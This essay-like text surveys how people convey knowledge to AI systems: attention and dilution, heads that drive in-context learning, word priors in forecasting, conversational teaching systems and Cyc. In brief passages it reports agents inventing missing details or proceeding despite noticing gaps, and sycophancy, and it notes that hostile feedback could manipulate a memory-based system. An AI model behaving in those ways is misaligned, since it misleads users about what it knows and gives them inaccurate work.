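The last step multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose one entry of the value vectors means "expect less" and is 1 for "holidays" and 0 for the other two. The output for that entry is then 0.79, and later steps can use it to make lower numbers more probable. In a real model the vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and few have a meaning that anyone can identify just by looking at them.

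"Holidays" carries the information about lower sales, even though "fall" is a separate token, because a transformer repeats attention in many layers. In a language model each token can draw on the tokens before it, so an early layer can mix information from "fall" into the vector for "holidays", and a later layer can pass the mixture on to the forecast. Each layer also has several heads, which run the same operation in parallel with their own tables of weights, so one head can match dates while another matches products. Even the very small language model used in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has 28 layers with 16 heads each.

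If the shopkeeper changes "fall" to "rise", the keys and values change, and the forecast may change too, even though every weight in the model stays the same. A sentence can therefore adjust the forecast without anyone having programmed a setting for it.

### How irrelevant text dilutes a sentence

Real contexts are longer than three tokens. If "holidays" still scores 2 but sits among a hundred other tokens that score 0, its weight is 7.39 / 107.39, or 0.07. The "expect less" entry drops from 0.79 to 0.07 even though the sentence and the query haven't changed. Researchers call this attention dilution.

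The toy case makes dilution look worse than it has to be because it holds the score at 2. Training can raise a relevant token's score, and the weight grows exponentially with the score. With a hundred competitors, a score of about 5.9 brings the weight back to 0.79. The toy case also has only one head, whereas a real sentence has several relevant tokens for different heads to attend to.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured how far apart scores are in practice. They fed about 4,000 tokens of code to two of Google's Gemma models. In the larger one, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.8 and went up to 32.7. A single token that scored 5.8 above 4,000 others would get a weight of about 0.08, while one that scored 32.7 above them would get practically all of the weight. So the average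 head can't pick a single token out of a long text, though some heads can.

Veličković and colleagues also proved that attention eventually becomes diluted as the number of tokens grows. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores never exceeds δ, no token among n can have a weight above exp(δ)/n. For a gap of 5.8 and a million tokens, that limit is 0.0003. They showed the effect in a tiny network trained to find the largest of up to 16 items. The network put nearly all its weight on the right item for sets of that size, but spread the weight more evenly as the sets grew.

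Gollapudi and colleagues found the same thing in a model that must name the document answering a question. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, about a million tokens. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. With 10,000 documents, the model named the right one for 0.2 per cent of the questions. Individual attention heads still gave the right document the top score more often than the model named it, so part of the information was present in the model but didn't reach the answer.

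Two changes recovered much of the loss. One limits how many documents take part in attention in the middle layers, and the other multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents. Together they raised the success rate to 20.0 per cent, close to the 20.2 per cent of a conventional search model built on the same network.

The toy case shows why a logarithm helps. If the relevant token scores s and the rest score 0, multiplying by ln n turns exp(s) into nˢ, and the weight becomes

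nˢ / (nˢ + n − 1)

For s = 2 and 101 tokens this is 0.99, and it gets closer to one as the text grows. For s = 1 it stays near a half at any length, and for a smaller s it still shrinks towards zero. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, studied a simplified transformer and found a boundary at log n. With much less scaling, the tokens' vectors all collapse into one direction, and with much more, tokens stop exchanging information. Their result explains why Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, scales its scores in this way.

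Other theorists think no single rule can be right. Hayase and Karakida (2026) argue in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the right amount of scaling depends on how many competing tokens score close to the top. *AdaRoPE* (2026) adds that different heads need different amounts. If Hayase and Karakida are right, a note about school holidays should dilute attention to the shopkeeper's sentence more than an equally long recipe for bread would, because the note's tokens will score nearly as high as the sentence's.

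### Heads that copy and heads that carry a task

Attention explains how a sentence could affect an answer. To find out how trained models actually use their context, researchers look for attention heads with a recognisable function, such as the well-known induction head. If a text contains "Monday bread, Tuesday cake, Monday", an induction head at the second "Monday" puts its weight on "bread", which followed the first "Monday", and makes "bread" more probable as the next word.

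*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the usual way of detecting them. The researcher gives the model a sequence of N tokens twice in a row and computes

I = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the weight that the head gives to token j when it processes token i. For each token in the second copy, the formula picks out the weight on the token that followed it in the first copy. A head that always does this scores 1.

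In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning. They had seen these heads appear during training at the same time as models got better at using earlier text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this explanation against a rival one, function-vector heads. These heads produce a compact code for a task, such as "give the capital of the country". Adding that code to a model's computation can make the model do the task without examples.

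Yin and Steinhardt tested how well 12 models could infer a task from ten examples after they disabled either induction heads or function-vector heads by replacing each head's output with its average. Disabling function-vector heads seriously hurt performance, and the damage grew with model size. In models with over a billion weights, disabling induction heads did little more damage than disabling random heads, as long as the function-vector heads were left intact. Some heads do both jobs, which had made induction heads look more important than they were.

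Much of the disagreement was about what to measure. Olsson and colleagues had compared how well a model predicts the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and on that measure induction heads matter more in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) found the same split. It also found that the loss from disabling induction heads keeps growing further into a text, while the loss from disabling function-vector heads soon levels off. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), two small models did no better than chance on artificial sequences without their induction heads. Copying therefore seems essential when the answer lies in a repeated pattern, and less so when the model has to work out what kind of task it faces.

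Some heads do more than copy. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave models sums with answers that were too high by one, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and traced how the models added the same extra one to a new sum. A few heads each contributed part of the "+1", and similar heads appeared in several other models.

These findings come from prompts that contain examples, but the shopkeeper supplies a sentence. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same tasks once as examples and once as short written instructions, then identified the 20 attention heads that contributed most to conveying the task in each form. The two sets shared only seven heads in two models with three billion weights, and only four in two larger models. In the best cases, adding the numerical code produced by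 the instruction heads to a model with no instruction in its context raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent.

Instructions also worked much better in models that had been further trained as chat assistants, whereas models without that training could already learn from examples. So the ability to follow instructions appears to come partly from how developers train assistants, and it could vary more between assistants than the ability to continue a pattern.

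Even the instruction experiments used commands, such as "map a country to its capital". None of these studies traces a description like "sales fall on public holidays" through the network to the number it changes.

### Words as a prior

Another approach ignores the heads and asks what rule the model's behaviour follows. On one long-standing theory, in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. A model has seen many kinds of text in training, and whatever stands in its context makes some continuations more plausible and others less. In Bayes' rule,

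odds afterwards = odds before × strength of the evidence

the odds before, or prior, would come from what the model learned in training, and the evidence from the examples in its context.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in November in *Variable names provide priors*, using very little language, just the names of columns in a table. They gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, rows from 20 scientific datasets, sometimes with the column names and sometimes without, and asked for a missing number. They scored the answers with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

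With five example rows, adding column names raised the median R² by 0.343 and helped in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. With a hundred rows the gain was only 0.04, because the model could by then learn from the data most of what the names would have added. Attaching the right names to the wrong columns cut the five-row gain to 0.046, and names from an unrelated field made predictions slightly worse. Names alone were not enough, since R² was −0.335 without any example rows. A model can infer the direction and rough shape of a relation from names, but it needs some data to estimate the amounts. Similarly, the experts in the previous section could describe how to steer a car, but not by how many degrees.

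In real data, names and numbers agree, so it is hard to know which of them the model follows. Ma and colleagues therefore built 25 tasks from textbook formulas in which they come apart. One is about how far a beam bends under a load. For a rectangular beam,

deflection = C / (width × depth³)

In the examples, width and depth were always equal, so the deflection depended on the fourth power of a single number. The examples therefore gave no evidence of whether width or depth has the larger effect. The model then had to predict the deflection of beams with unequal sides. A beam 100 wide and 200 deep bends a quarter as much as one 200 wide and 100 deep, so a model that mixes up width and depth will be far off.

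Each task came in an original version with the correct names, a swapped version with the two names exchanged, and an anonymous version with neutral labels. The numbers were identical in all of them. Ma and colleagues compared a model's prediction ŷ for a pair of inputs with its prediction for the same pair reversed:

T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)]

Here f is the true formula. T is 1 if the model follows the original names and −1 if it follows the swapped ones. If a model predicted that the deep beam would bend half as much as the wide one, instead of a quarter as much, T would be 0.5.

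T was higher with the original names than with the swapped names in 92.1 per cent of 2,500 paired comparisons. In 68.6 per cent, it was positive with the original names and negative with the swapped ones. With neutral labels, the median T was 0. Only the names differed, so they must have caused the difference. This is some of the cleanest evidence that models treat words as knowledge about numbers.

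Ma and colleagues then replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. When all five did, the median T fell from 0.89 to −0.24. Without names, five such examples brought it from 0 down to −0.86. The names held the predictions back, as a prior should. The researchers modelled this with an ideal Bayesian observer:

T = 2 / (1 + exp(−(a − k × b))) − 1

where a is the strength of the prior, b is the strength of one contradicting example, and k is the number of such examples. Setting a to 2.5 and b to 0.6 gives 0.85 with no contradictions and −0.24 with five. Setting a to 0, for a model without names, gives −0.91 after five. These are close to the measured values. In a longer test with 20 examples, Ma and colleagues fitted the observer to cases with at most five contradictions, and it predicted the results for 8 to 20 contradictions well in four of the five models.

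The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2, which gave the names very little weight. On a scale from 0 (the names have no effect) to 1 (the examples have no effect), it averaged 0.04, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.81. The topic also mattered, and on a task about soil strength, the models as a group followed the names even when every example contradicted them.

These results fit the Bayesian theory, but they only describe behaviour. A network could behave this way without computing anything like Bayes' rule internally. The name "depth" only brings out physics that the model already has in its weights, whereas a statement about next month's street closure has to supply information that no training text contained.

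### Text and numbers in forecasting

Forecasting tests can check that, because their texts include facts about particular machines, roads and shops. The cash machine that will be out of reach comes from a benchmark that Williams and colleagues built in 2024, in which every forecast needs the accompanying text. The score measures error, so lower is better. Half of its weight goes to the period that the text is about (for the cash machine, the days without access), and forecasts that break a limit stated in the text receive an added penalty.

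The best model in the original tests was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, and the text reduced its error by 67.1 per cent. On tasks whose text included timeless facts, such as the shopkeeper's sentence about holidays, its error was 0.174, compared with 0.314 for the best forecaster that used only numbers. On tasks with information about the future, the figures were 0.075 and 0.292. Information about causes helped much less, with errors of 0.398 and 0.438. Williams and colleagues also saw a few very large errors, such as one by GPT-4o when a text used scientific notation. The smallest model they tested did worse with the text than without it.

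*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models. Adding text cut the error from 0.509 to 0.114 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.457 to 0.108 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.504 to 0.271 for GPT-5.2. Without the text, all three were about as good at extending a curve as Chronos, a specialised forecaster with an error of 0.492, so their advantage came from reading the text.

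One worked example from the past, with its own text and outcome, also helped 14 of 16 models. It cut small models' error by 14 to 56 per cent. The strongest models gained little, since they could already use the text without an example. A shopkeeper with a weaker model could therefore add last year's May holiday and its sales to the sentence.

In *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026) found that a text about the case being forecast improved forecasts with every language model they tried, while a text from a different case was no better than none. This rules out the explanation that any sensible-looking text helps, perhaps by making the model more careful. They also trained their own forecaster to read text, and its error rose by 26.5 per cent when they swapped the texts. The size of the benefit is harder to interpret, because a language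 model had written the texts after seeing the outcome and the researchers kept only those that helped GPT-5.2. Notes that people write in the course of their work will be vaguer and sometimes wrong.

*Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic situation, in which the useful facts were hidden among thousands of documents. A Gemini model's error fell from 0.341 to 0.253 when it was given the right text. When a research agent (a program that searches documents and writes up what it finds) had to supply the text, the result was usually worse than with no text at all, and in one case the error rose to 0.649. Four of the five agents recovered less than 5 per cent of the useful facts and brought back convincing distractions instead, such as the right event in the wrong period. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex, found 28 per cent, but the Gemini model's error with its reports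 was about the same as with no text.

Here again the machine has to pick out the relevant facts, which was Bar-Hillel's worry. A person who types the right sentence has already picked them out, so it is worth asking the shopkeeper even when the same information is somewhere in the shop's files.

Recent systems combine a numerical model with a language model. In *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026), the numerical model generates several possible futures, and the language model selects those that fit the text best. *TSFM Meets LLM* also uses a numerical forecaster to produce the numbers, because a language model alone is worse at handling patterns over time and at estimating uncertainty. In both designs, people can still supply their knowledge in ordinary sentences.

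### Breadth, cost and compliance

The best argument for plain words is probably that they cover so many subjects. Before anyone can write a formula, someone has to define its vocabulary, and a vocabulary for holidays is useless for beams. The forecasting texts covered electricity, traffic, unemployment and fire brigades, and nobody had to design a notation for any of them. A model can also take in kinds of facts its developers never thought of, such as a street closure.

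Using words also takes little effort for the person who has the knowledge. The shopkeeper doesn't need to learn logic, choose a number such as 0.8 or wait for an engineer to check a translation. In the study of variable names, the researchers wrote no explanations. Adding an instruction to treat the names as informative improved the median R² by only 0.014.

Adding an exception in English takes a few more words: "Sales fall on public holidays, except at the beach shop in summer." A formal version would need new variables for the shop and the season, and somebody would have to decide when summer starts. McCarthy wanted speakers to be able to add afterthoughts like this, which is even easier in English than in his formulas.

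One objection to plain sentences is that nothing forces the model to follow them. A semantic probabilistic layer gives a forbidden answer a probability of zero, but softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly zero or one. Even a weight of 0.99 only ensures that information reaches the next step. Later layers combine it with everything else in the context and the model's weights, and may not use it. Ashok and colleagues found models that correctly explained how a text should change a forecast but then failed to improve the forecast. A solver also can't warn the shopkeeper that two plain sentences contradict each other.

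Defenders of plain words can reply that data should override a sentence when the sentence is wrong. If the shop is next to a beach, a strict rule will keep producing bad holiday forecasts, but a model that treats the sentence as a prior will move towards the sales figures as they accumulate. This is a good argument for knowledge that holds most of the time, but not for a requirement, such as never ordering more than the cold store can hold.

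It also assumes that the model gives the sentence a reasonable weight, which the user cannot set directly. A developer who adds a penalty to a loss, by contrast, chooses how much the rule counts. In the study by Ma and colleagues, how strongly names outweighed contrary examples ranged from 0.04 to 0.81 across the five models. If the models differ as much with full sentences, a shopkeeper who switches models could change how much the sentence about holidays counts without noticing.

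## Supplying knowledge through conversation

The shopkeeper can write a useful sentence about holidays because they already know what the forecasting program is missing. Often nobody knows this in advance. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) describe a participant who had to write down which email addresses a website should accept. The participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk", but later accepted user@domain.edu. The written rule was too narrow, which became clear only when the participant judged a specific address.

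A conversation brings up such cases one at a time. The system can ask about something the person hasn't thought of, and the person can explain what is wrong with an answer. People teach new colleagues in much the same way, mostly when something comes up.

### Letting the system ask

Li, Tamkin and colleagues call their method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about one of three subjects: email addresses, articles they would like to read, and when, if ever, it is right to steal a loaf of bread. One version used only yes-or-no questions. In it, one participant answered yes when asked whether stealing bread to feed a starving child was ethical. When asked next about someone who could afford the bread but found the store closed, the participant said no, because the theft would damage the store. Other versions used open questions or had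 GPT-4 make up examples for people to judge.

GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict the participant's answers to new cases. Its score for each case was the probability it had given to the participant's actual answer. For example, if it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the participant said no, it scored 0.2. For comparison, other participants wrote a short paragraph about what they wanted.

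The experiments had 388 participants. Yes-or-no interviews led to better predictions than written paragraphs on all three subjects, although the groups were too small to rule out chance for the bread question. Across all the versions, interviews had a modest lead, beating paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons on one measure and 7 of 10 on another. For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. Participants generally found the interviews no more tiring than writing, and often less tiring.

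Much of what GATE drew out was preference rather than knowledge, but the shopkeeper's sentence leaves out the same kind of detail as the participant's email rule. A forecasting program could ask whether the day before a holiday is busier than usual, which the shopkeeper may well know but not have thought to mention.

### Corrections that the system keeps

Someone who can't say in advance what a system needs may still notice a bad answer. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) gave the language model GPT-3 a memory of users' corrections. In one example, a user asks what word is similar to "good", and the model replies that the homophone of "good" is "wood". The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and the system stores this explanation with the question. When the user later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the most similar stored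 question and adds its explanation to the context, and the model answers "amazed".

The model also includes its interpretation of the question in its answers, as in "the homophone of good is", so users can spot a misunderstanding even when they don't know the right answer.

The share of questions about words that the model understood correctly rose from 37 to 98 per cent. Filling the context with as many recent corrections as would fit raised it only to 80 per cent, so picking out the relevant one helped. On judgements about everyday conduct, where similar cases may have few words in common, accuracy rose from 34.4 to 45.2 per cent. Madaan and colleagues generated all the corrections from the known right answers, so their simulated user was never mistaken.

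*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) presents TeachMe, a program that gives reasons for each answer and lets users correct its facts. When a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny, TeachMe answers yes, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe still answers yes, now giving the reason that a magnet can attract copper. The user marks this as false, and TeachMe changes its answer. When asked later about a copper pan, it retrieves the correction from memory and answers correctly. The user's first correction exposed a second mistake, which a list written beforehand would probably have missed.

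Eight of the researchers' colleagues each corrected TeachMe on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. Its score on 26 related questions rose from 38 to 55 per cent. Over the eight sessions, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. One of the seven was about which animal uses gills to breathe. TeachMe had answered salmon, but then retrieved a user's remark that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, and this irrelevant fact changed its answer to penguins.

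Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also ran a larger test with simulated corrections and examined 50 of the questions that TeachMe still got wrong. In 27 of them, the fact it needed was in its memory but the search failed to find it. The memory held about 2,000 sentences at most, far fewer than the millions of facts that worried Bar-Hillel.

### Teaching a new command

People also tell assistants how to do things. *Instructable Intelligent Personal Agent* (Azaria, Krishnamurthy and Mitchell, 2016) describes LIA, an email program that offers to learn any command it doesn't recognise. For example, when a user types "forward charlie", LIA asks whether the user would like to teach it the command. The user agrees and lists the steps: create a new email, set the recipient to Charlie's address, copy the subject and body of the current email, and send it. LIA carries out the steps during the lesson, which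 confirms that they work.

LIA then looks for parts of the command that also occur in the steps. It finds "charlie" in both and replaces it with a blank:

forward x = create an email, set the recipient to x's address, copy the subject and body, send

After this lesson the user can also forward an email to Bob.

Azaria and colleagues recruited 123 people online to handle a series of emails containing requests. Teaching LIA was optional, but 46 of the 50 people who finished taught it commands and reused them. The researchers estimated that this saved each finisher about 12 minutes. The estimate is somewhat generous because it counts every step in a taught command as a saving and doesn't subtract the command the user still had to type. It also leaves out the 73 people who didn't finish, although many of them left within minutes and showed no sign of struggling. Programming experience made little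 difference to how much people gained from teaching.

A current assistant does not need to be taught how to forward email, but the same kind of exchange would still be useful for teaching it a routine that only one office follows.

### CORGI and the unstated parts of a command

LIA's users had to spell out every step. In *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning*, Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied what people leave out of commands. They collected 160 commands of the form "if… then… because…". In one, a user wants an early alarm if it snows at night, because they want to get to work on time. The user presumes that the snow will be heavy enough to slow traffic and that the next day is a working day, since otherwise the early alarm would serve no purpose. The "because" part helps to identify these hidden constraints. Someone who wanted to see snow for the first time, for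 example, would be happy to wake up for a few flakes.

Their program, CORGI, looks for these presumptions by trying to prove that the action will achieve the goal:

S ∧ A ∧ K → G

S is the state (it snows), A is the action (the alarm goes off early), G is the goal (getting to work on time), and K is a knowledge base of 228 handwritten facts and rules. CORGI translates the three parts of the command into formulas and works backwards from the goal. It looks for a rule that ends in getting to work on time, then tries to prove that rule's conditions using other rules, whose conditions it must prove in turn. In this proof, more than two inches of snow cause traffic, traffic makes the journey longer, a longer journey requires leaving earlier, and waking earlier makes this possible. The command doesn't specify how much snow falls, so CORGI reports the condition of more than two inches as a presumption.

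An ordinary prover accepts only exact matches, but people word the same request differently. "Wake me up early morning" becomes wake(me, early_morning), while "make sure I am awake early morning" becomes awake(i, early_morning). CORGI therefore uses a small neural network, trained on successful proofs, to represent rules and terms as vectors, and it accepts a match if the vectors are close enough.

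If CORGI has no rule that leads to the goal, it asks the user for one. In a sample dialogue, a user who wants to remain dry asks for a reminder to bring an umbrella if it is going to rain. CORGI asks, "How do I know if 'I remain dry'?" The user answers, "If I have my umbrella." CORGI then asks how it can know that the user has the umbrella, and the user answers, "If you remind me to bring an umbrella." These answers connect the goal to the action, so the proof succeeds, and CORGI keeps the new rules.

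In the user study, 28 people each worked through the same ten commands. Four knew CORGI well, and the other 24 had never used it. Arabshahi and colleagues later reran the proofs without the users' answers, and again with a prover that always found the right match. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which CORGI completed a proof.

| | New users | Users who knew CORGI |
|---|---|---|
| Without users' answers | 0 | 0 |
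| With users' answers | 15.6 | 35.0 |
| With users' answers and perfect matching | 21.6 | 45.7 |

All of CORGI's successes depended on what people told it. But the study used only ten commands, and the small knowledge base left a lot for users to supply. Familiarity with the system made a larger difference than perfect matching did, but the size of that difference is uncertain because only four users were experienced.

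Experienced users knew that an answer had to link the goal back to the action. A new user, asked how to know that the home stays dry in a thunderstorm, answered "if the floor is not wet". The answer was sensible, but the question was badly worded because it asked for a sign that the home was dry when CORGI needed a cause, such as closed windows. Another user had asked for a reminder the day before a water shut-off and explained, "If I am reminded about a water shut off I can fill bottles". The knowledge was right, but CORGI could process only one step of the reasoning at a time.

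A follow-up paper, *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues, 2021), changed the questions to multiple choice. When CORGI failed, a new program, CLUE, offered the user up to five possible explanations from a language model trained on commonsense knowledge. For example, it asked why bringing an umbrella helps the user stay warm, and the user could choose "Because I stay dry" and add an explanation. The options also showed users what sort of answer the program needed. In 288 attempts, CORGI alone completed 65 proofs and CLUE added 23, which raised the success rate from about 23 to 31 per cent.

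Current language models would have little trouble with the sentence about the bottles, so that part of CORGI's difficulty no longer applies. But people still find it hard to know what knowledge a system lacks, and better language understanding helps only if the system asks for the right information.

### How well current models ask

CORGI asked its user for help when its proof failed. A language model gets no such signal, since it can always continue a text, even a plan with a gap in it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests when agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps, ask for help. In one of the patterns it identifies, an agent holds a confident but wrong belief and detects no gap. An assistant that tells its user to walk to the car wash is in much the same position, because it has found nothing to ask about.

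Agents that notice missing information don't always ask for it. In experiments for *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the task description with a meaningless placeholder and let agents ask what the task was. In some responses, the agent noted that the information was missing but went ahead anyway. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them, and a test of ten models that found they asked too little, especially later in a dialogue.

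Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested nine current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. Each model received every task once in its original wording and four times in the words of simulated users, who might leave things out or add their own conditions. Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the users' wording. The models could ask up to five questions per task, but they asked only 609 in 3,330 runs, and 24 per cent of these were about a requirement the user had left out.

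Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not improve its score on the users' requests, which went from 0.434 to 0.421. In most of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user asked for but got something wrong. Only 17.1 per cent lost points solely because of requirements that the user never mentioned. Li, Cao and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with 451 people, which found that simulated users gave more complete information at the start, so that share may be higher with real people.

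A question can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a table by calendar quarter before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. They express the loss as a limit on what an answer is worth at time t:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(0) is the answer's value at the start, and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. If 60 per cent of those actions depended on a wrong guess, the answer can be worth at most 40 per cent of its original value.

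To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues removed information from tasks and supplied it at set points. They scored agents by the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed. On one set of fairly short tasks, agents scored 0.40 without the goal. They scored 0.78 if they learned it a tenth of the way through, but 0.50 at three tenths and 0.39 at seven tenths. Information about which data to use kept its value until about halfway through. The samples were small, but the early drop for goals was steep.

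The researchers also let three models decide for themselves when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through a session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three and may time their questions better.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that asking users for clarification would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal is incomplete or ambiguous, but would do little to stop agents from breaking constraints. This is discouraging for hidden constraints, because users are unlikely to mention them unless asked.

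Developers can train models to get better at asking questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question for 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and it was right about whether a question was necessary 84 per cent of the time across both vague and clear instructions. For *HiL-Bench*, researchers trained a fairly small model to ask for help, and the improvement carried over to kinds of task it had not been trained on.

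### The cost of a question

A system that asked about everything would find most of what it lacks, and few people would put up with it. Li, Tamkin and colleagues describe the trade-off as a total that the system should keep low:

α × effort + β × error

Effort is the user's time and trouble, error is how far the system's decisions differ from the user's own, and α and β are their weights. Suppose the shopkeeper would spend two minutes to remove one percentage point of error. A question that takes a minute to answer is then worth asking only if it removes at least half a point.

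The score in *HiL-Bench* also penalises needless questions. It combines precision (P), the share of questions that uncover a real gap, with recall (R), the share of gaps that the agent uncovers:

score = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them with ten questions, P is 0.4, R is 0.8 and the score is 0.53. An agent that finds all five with 50 questions scores only 0.18.

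*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask only about things that matter to a programming task and that the user can answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The user was again simulated and, unlike a real person, would answer any number of questions.

The effort required of users varied across the studies with real people. GATE's interviews were no harder than writing a paragraph, but CORGI's users needed about 20 minutes for ten commands, and most of them could have set an alarm by hand in less time. Questions are easier to justify when the answer will be useful again, as with the shopkeeper's holidays, than when it concerns a single errand.

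### Answers spread over many turns

Even good questions produce scattered answers, which the model then has to put together. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models by giving them the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to guess at what was missing, attempt a full solution too early and then rely on that attempt.

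However, the simulated users in this experiment were unusually passive. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that they didn't object when a model assumed something wrong. Rewriting the input to make the user's intention clear recovered much of the loss. Both results suggest a simple precaution. After asking its questions, the system can list everything it has learned, let the person check the list, and then work from it.

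### When the user is wrong

The person who checks the list may also be mistaken. TeachMe's user was right that magnets don't attract copper, but wrong about what many pennies are made of. American pennies made since 1982 are mostly zinc, and British pennies made since 1992 are copper-plated steel, which magnets attract. The user's correction therefore made TeachMe change an answer that was right for modern British pennies.

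Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. A memory makes the problem worse, because one false correction can affect many later answers. Madaan and colleagues assumed in their experiments that users would not give hostile feedback, and they warn that a malicious user could use such feedback to gain control of a real system. A memory shared by several people may also contain contradictions, for instance if two of the shopkeeper's employees disagree about which holidays are quiet.

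A system that never accepts corrections would be no better, since nobody could teach it anything. TeachMe checks the reasoning behind each answer against its own beliefs, which can stop a false correction from taking effect. But the same check sometimes made it reject a good argument because it classed a true statement as false.

A program can test some corrections against evidence. A forecasting program can compare the shopkeeper's claim with past holiday sales, much as Statsformer tests a language model's suggestions on data. In the penny example, TeachMe could have asked which country the coin came from and when it was made.

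## Can common sense be written down?

In conversation, missing knowledge comes out one piece at a time, and only when somebody notices the gap. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down everyday knowledge in advance. Other researchers later asked volunteers to supply it, or found that models had learned much of it from text. Some philosophers had argued well before 1984 that people could never put all of it into words.

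### Cyc and common sense by hand

Lenat called his project Cyc, from "encyclopedia", though he wanted it to hold what encyclopedias leave out. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples: you have to be awake to eat, you cannot remember events that have not happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Writers assume their readers know such things, and Lenat thought that stating them to another person would probably confuse or insult that person.

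Lenat chose to write Cyc's common-sense entries by hand because he saw no other way to start. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", readers know that "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. A program needs common sense to work this out, so it cannot start acquiring common sense by reading. Lenat planned to write about a million entries by hand, which Cyc would use from the mid-1990s to learn more from text. He admitted that he had started with little chance of success.

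*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found common sense to write down. They took random passages and looked for places where the author had relied on the reader's knowledge. For example, if somebody led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", the reader knows the wet head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. The staff then made each entry as general as they could, so that "horses have heads" became "animals have heads". Generalizing also reduced the number of rules they had to write. Keeping 10,000 kinds of living thing apart would take about 50 million rules of the form "no moose is a mouse". The staff instead wrote one rule saying that two kinds in the biological classification are separate unless one is part of the other.

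Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc reasons with the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The answer follows from six entries, including that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people smile when something makes them happy. In logic, the entry about love is

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

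The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the entries until it reaches a contradiction, so it concludes that the person is smiling. It can then show every step as an explanation. Since each entry is only usually true, the result is a strong argument and not a proof.

Reasoning in a logic as expressive as English is very slow, so Cyc's developers added over 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, such as one that looks up whether one place is inside another. They eventually turned off the general theorem prover because it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Cyc came to depend on the special-purpose reasoners as well as its entries, and people had to build both.

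Cyc had about a million handwritten entries by 1995 and tens of millions by 2023, after 2,000 person-years of work. Larger teams generally got less done. The project found customers, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. But *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception elsewhere lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed to outsiders.

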